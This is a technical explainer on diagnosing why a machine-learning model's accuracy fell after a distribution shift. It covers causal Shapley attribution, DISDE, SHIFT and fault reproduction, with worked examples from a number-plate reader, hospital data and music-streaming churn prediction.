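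The gap between a cause's share and the accuracy regained by repairing it can be wider when two causes overlap. Suppose a dead lamp or a dirty lens alone lowers accuracy by 5 points, and both together also lower it by only 5 because they spoil the same pictures. Each gets a share of 2.5 points, but repairing just one regains nothing.

The shares also depend on how the investigator counts the causes. Suppose the firmware update has two parts that do harm only together. If the investigator treats them as separate causes, the share of the prevalence shift falls from 4 points to 3.3, even though the events at the car park are the same. If the report also gives the accuracy for all four combinations of the update and the shift, the reader can work out the gain from each repair.

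### Estimating combinations that never occurred

The operator of a real car park would have pictures from before both changes and from after both, but perhaps none taken with the old firmware after the new series came out. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, describe a way to estimate the missing combinations:

1. Draw a causal graph like the causal system maps of Leest and colleagues. The probability of a whole case is then a product of separate distributions, one for each variable given its direct causes. At the car park these are P(character) and P(picture | character), and they are the candidates for blame.
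2. List every set of candidates, which game theorists call a coalition. For each one, imagine a world in which the distributions in the coalition have changed and the others have not. The value of the coalition is the model's performance in that world minus its original performance.
3. Estimate that performance by giving the old cases importance weights. The weight is the probability of the case under the changed distribution divided by its probability under the old one. If several distributions have changed, multiply their weights.
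4. Calculate each candidate's Shapley value from the values of the coalitions.

In the example, the share of 8s rises from 50 to 90 percent, so each old picture of an 8 gets a weight of 1.8 and each old picture of a B gets 0.2. The weighted error with the old firmware is 0.5 × 1.8 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 5.5 percent, which matches the accuracy of 94.5 percent in the table.

Nobody can look up the probability of a whole picture, so the method trains two classifiers to tell old cases from new. One sees the variable and its direct causes, and the other sees only the causes:

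weight = [P(new | variable, causes) / P(old | variable, causes)] × [P(old | causes) / P(new | causes)]

Suppose the odds that a case is new are 4 to 1 given the variable and its causes, but 2 to 1 given the causes alone. The weight is then 4/2 = 2.

If the weights are exact, a distribution gets a share of zero when it did not change or when its change did not affect the model's performance. A change that improves performance gets a share with the opposite sign to one that reduces it. The method requires labelled cases from both periods, a correct graph and a record of every variable in it. The old data must also include every kind of case in the new data, because weighting can only change how much each old case counts.

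In a test on hospital records, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care on patients from the US Midwest, after removing some of the older ones. They then tested it on 250 patients from the South. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5 percent, to the patients' ages. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6 percent. The method had therefore found a cause the researchers had planted. Nobody knows the true shares of the other causes, but the method also gave correct answers on artificial data with known causes.

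*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes how Shapley values can also divide a change in the data themselves, such as a shift in the average of one variable, among its causes. These shares do not measure the effect on accuracy.

### One drop with two correct attributions

The causal graph matters because the same drop can have different causes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Y as φ times X, with the squared error as its loss. Suppose that Y causes X. Y varies around an average of μ₁ with a standard deviation of 1, and X is Y plus random noise of the same size. The average of Y then moves to μ₂. Alternatively, suppose that X causes Y in the same way, and the average of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In both cases the loss rises by

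(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²)

The whole drop in accuracy is due to a change in P(Y) (a prevalence shift) if the label Y causes the input X, or to a change in P(X) (a covariate shift) if X causes Y. The causal direction cannot be determined from the size of the drop.

An investigator can use labelled data from both periods to tell the two cases apart, because P(X|Y) stays fixed in one and P(Y|X) in the other, but only by assuming that just one distribution changed. For example, if Y causes X, φ is 0.5, and the average of Y moves from 0 to 2, the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.5. An investigator who draws the arrow from Y to X will attribute the whole increase to the prevalence shift. A colleague who draws it from X to Y will find that P(X) and P(Y|X) have both changed, attribute the whole increase to P(Y|X), and diagnose concept shift, even though both calculations fit the data perfectly.

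An experiment can settle which way a causal arrow points when observation cannot. Putting mud on a number plate changes the picture, but editing the picture does not change the plate, so the arrow runs from plate to picture. The direction can be less obvious for labels. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on images of tissue from five hospitals, and it attributed most of the drop in accuracy between hospitals to the images, P(X), and little to how labels depend on images, P(Y|X). They drew the arrow from image to label because pathologists had made the labels by looking at the images. If Y means the disease itself, the arrow should point the other way, because a tumour changes how the tissue looks. The candidate causes of the drop would then be changes in how often tumours occur and in how tissue looks with and without them.

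### Scanner or annotator

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to separate the effect of a different scanner from that of a different annotator. The models outlined lesions in brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis from four medical centres, and seven annotators drew the reference outlines. The researchers measured performance by the Dice score, twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. The table gives the average loss attributed to each cause, in percent, with its spread.

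| What differed between training and test | Due to the images | Due to the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 7.4 ± 8.9 |
| The medical centre | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 2.6 ± 5.8 |

The averages indicate the right cause in both experiments, but the spreads are larger than the averages, so a single comparison could easily indicate the wrong one. The researchers suggest that the experiments did not fully isolate the causes, for instance because different annotators may have labelled different cases. Weights estimated from so few patients may also have been inaccurate. Gordaliza and colleagues recommend checking the method on artificial data with known causes. With so few patients, auditing the labels blind and scanning a fixed test object would be more reliable.

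### Splitting a drop without a causal graph

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents DISDE, a method that needs no graph. It divides a rise in errors among three causes: more of the familiar cases that were already hard, a changed relation between inputs and true classes, and poor performance on unfamiliar cases.

The relation can be compared only on cases that occur in both periods. DISDE therefore constructs a shared mix of cases, in which a case is common only if it is common in both the old and the new data. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of case x, its frequency in the shared mix is proportional to

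p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose the car park has a snowy month, and the system also begins to misread more plates in the dark.

| | Share of old pictures | Share of new pictures | Share of the shared mix | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 75% | 25% | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| Darkness | 25% | 25% | 40% | 6% | 11% |
| Snow | 0% | 50% | 0% | Unknown | 20% |

The overall error rate rises from 2.25 to 13 percent. DISDE splits the increase of 10.75 points by moving from the old data to the new in three steps:

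- Applying the old error rates to the shared mix instead of the old mix raises the error from 2.25 to 3 percent, so hard but familiar cases account for 0.75 points.
- Replacing the old error rates with the new ones, still in the shared mix, raises it from 3 to 5 percent, so the changed relation accounts for 2 points.
- Moving from the shared mix to the new mix raises it from 5 to 13 percent, so unfamiliar cases account for 8 points.

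For real data, the weights come from a classifier that tells old cases from new ones. If both samples are the same size, each old case is weighted in proportion to the probability that it is new, and each new case in proportion to the probability that it is old. A picture of snow gets a weight of zero because no old picture could show snow.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that predict whether people have a job and models that classify land use in satellite images. The table gives the points of accuracy lost to each cause.

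| Model and test | Hard but familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: trained in West Virginia, tested in Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Jobs: trained only on people up to 25, tested on all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Jobs: trained on too many people up to 25, tested on all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images: ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
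| Satellite images: training for stable features | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The model trained in West Virginia was 70 percent accurate there and 61 percent accurate in Maryland. The researchers had left education out of its inputs on purpose, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. With education included, a model trained in West Virginia was 70 percent accurate in Maryland too. A large "changed relation" can therefore mean that an important variable is missing, even if that variable affects people in the same way in both places.

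A large value for the unfamiliar-cases part does not always mean that new data is needed, because this part includes cases that were merely less common in training. It accounted for most of the drop in the model trained on too many young people, but reweighting the existing training data raised that model's accuracy on all ages from 69 to 80 percent. The model trained on nobody over 25 did need data on older people, which raised its accuracy from 66 to 73 percent.

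How the drop is divided among causes also depends on how the investigator describes the cases, as the two satellite models show. Researchers trained both models on images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 and later. DISDE compared the cases using each model's own learned features. One model's training favoured features that look the same in both periods. Fewer cases then looked unfamiliar, but the same features went with different classes in the later images, and accuracy fell by about as much (7.0 points instead of 7.4).

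DISDE needs enough labelled new cases to measure performance, but it doesn't need enough to train a new model. It also needs overlap between the old and new cases, and a performance measure that averages over individual cases.

### Finding which groups declined

An average drop of 2 points could come from a drop of 20 points in a tenth of the cases. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIFT, a framework for finding such groups. The user first chooses the smallest group that matters, such as 5 percent of cases, and the largest acceptable drop. SHIFT then runs tests at two levels.

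At the upper level, it tests whether a covariate shift has reduced accuracy by more than the limit in any group of at least that size, and whether a change in P(Y|X) has done so in any such group. It uses part of the data to find the group that seems worst affected and the rest to test that group, to avoid exaggerating the decline.

If SHIFT finds such a group, it tests at the lower level whether a change in one or a few variables can explain the decline. Unlike a usual test, it flags a variable when the data do not contradict the explanation, so in a small sample it may flag one only because there is too little evidence to rule it out. Singh and colleagues leave it to an expert to check which flagged variable is the real cause.

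One test used a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. The researchers had 7,468 records from the academic hospital where the model was trained and 6,515 from a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients. Accuracy was 6.1 points lower at the second hospital on average, but 15.4 points lower in a group that made up 41.8 percent of its patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both the covariate shift and the change in P(Y|X). The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, SHIFT no longer found a significant decline due to covariate shift, so the apparent difference between patients came at least partly from how the data was extracted.

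Another model, trained on 3,166 people in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana. SHIFT found a group of about half the people there for whom accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and flagged the demographic variables. The researchers then compared two repairs by the probability that the model ranks a random person with public insurance above a random person without it. Updating the model only for this group and these variables raised that probability from 69.2 to 74.8 percent, while retraining it for everyone raised it to 73.0 percent. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the targeted update may not be better.

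SHIFT needs labels from both periods but no causal graph. It can also miss real declines. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each period, it detected a harmful change in P(Y|X) within one group in only 56 percent of runs, while the two older tests detected it in 26 and 6 percent.

DISDE suits an investigator deciding whether to collect new data, reweight the old data or look for a missing variable. SHIFT is better when accuracy may have fallen much more for some groups than for others, or when the cause may be a single faulty input, as at the two hospitals. Both work with recorded inputs, so neither alone can distinguish a change in the world from a change in how it was recorded.

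### Changed behaviour or a failed join

The music-streaming example posed the same problem, because changed habits and a failed join can cause the same drop in recorded listening. Leest and colleagues measured what happens when someone assumes the wrong cause. They took a model that predicts which subscribers will leave, and estimated its current performance without using any current labels. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity s with the share a of alarms that are correct:

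F1 = 2sa / (s + a)

They simulated a change in behaviour by increasing the share of users with little activity, and a failed join by setting the activity of a random half of the users to zero. The table gives the error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged over 30 repetitions.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
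| The join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A small example shows why the two methods did well in opposite cases. Of 100 users, 10 have stopped listening, and 8 of these will leave. Of the 90 who still listen, 10 will leave. Later, 55 users have zero activity in the records.

Reweighting assumes that recorded activity means the same as before. It therefore treats all 55 as people who have stopped listening and predicts that 80 percent of them (44) will leave, along with 5 of the 45 remaining listeners, for a total of 49. This is right if 45 listeners really stopped. Optimal transport matches each new record to an old one so that the values change as little as possible overall, and keeps the old outcomes. It therefore predicts that 18 people will leave, as before. This is right if a failed join erased the records of 45 people who are still listening.

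When both changes had happened, each method misinterpreted part of what had changed. Assuming no change gave the smallest error, perhaps because the two changes affected the F1 score in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

The recorded activity is the same in both versions of the example, so no analysis of it can tell them apart. Labels help when they arrive, but they may not identify the cause. If only 13 of the 55 users with zero activity leave, the join may have failed, or 45 people may really have stopped listening but kept their subscriptions because the price had fallen, which would be a concept shift. A record of whether the join succeeded for each user distinguishes these two explanations. For other faults, the useful records are the version of the program that processed each case and the age of the data it used.

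With such records, Leest and colleagues reproduce the fault on old cases whose outcomes they know. If the join failed for half the users, they blank the same fields for a random half of the users in the old cases. They then reweight the old cases to match the new population. For this they use only variables that the fault did not affect, or users for whom the join worked. They run the model on these cases to estimate its current performance, then run it again with one fault repaired to find the gain from that repair under present conditions. For the firmware, this gain corresponds to the 9 points, not its Shapley share of 7.

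In tests on the subscriber data with both missing values and natural changes over time, the combined method's average error in F1 was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for reweighting and 0.16 for optimal transport. On loan data with missing values, it did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.034 compared with 0.029.

The researchers also followed the subscriber model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults. In the sixth week, the join failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little. In the ninth, correcting a mix-up of currency units offered by far the largest gain, but the estimated gain was slightly negative when the researchers ignored the change in the population. In the twelfth, restoring an outdated table of listening activity would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the share of people leaving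 nearly doubled for unknown reasons. In the main tests, the researchers gave the method a correct list of the faults, which a real operator may not have.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on which records and labels the investigator has.

| What is available | What to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original recordings and every version of the system | Rerun each combination of changes and measure the result | The replay may leave out a change in live operation |
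| Labels from both periods, a trusted causal graph and overlap | Estimate the combinations with weights and calculate Shapley values | The graph may be wrong or incomplete |
| Labels from both periods and overlap, but no graph | Use DISDE for the overall drop, or SHIFT for groups if there are thousands of cases | A change in recording can look like a change in the world |
| Device or data-path records and old labels, but no new labels | Reproduce the recorded faults on old cases | Unrecorded faults and concept shift stay hidden |
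| None of these | Label a random sample of new cases and start keeping records | The sample may be too small to show differences between groups |

The investigator can combine these options. At the car park, they could rerun the pictures to measure the effect of a new scaling program and use weights only for the change in the mix of cars. An investigator who knows only part of the causal graph may still be able to calculate Shapley values, because *ShapShift* (2026) mentions a method that only requires dividing the inputs into two groups. Roschewitz and colleagues' method for identifying shifts without labels and the alarms from WATCH can help the investigator choose which kinds of shift to include, but they do not measure how much each shift lowered accuracy.

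Before trusting any method that uses weights, the investigator should check how much the old and new cases overlap. If a classifier can tell almost every new case from the old ones, a few old cases will carry nearly all the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each case. With the weights needed after the theatre opened, 10 for dark pictures and about 0.53 for daylight ones, a reference set of 2,000 old pictures gives about as much precision as 380 unweighted ones. If the new pictures show snow and no old picture does, the effective sample size does not reveal this, because the weights cover only the old pictures. The investigator has to look at the new pictures to notice the snow, and then label some of them to find out how well the system reads plates in it.
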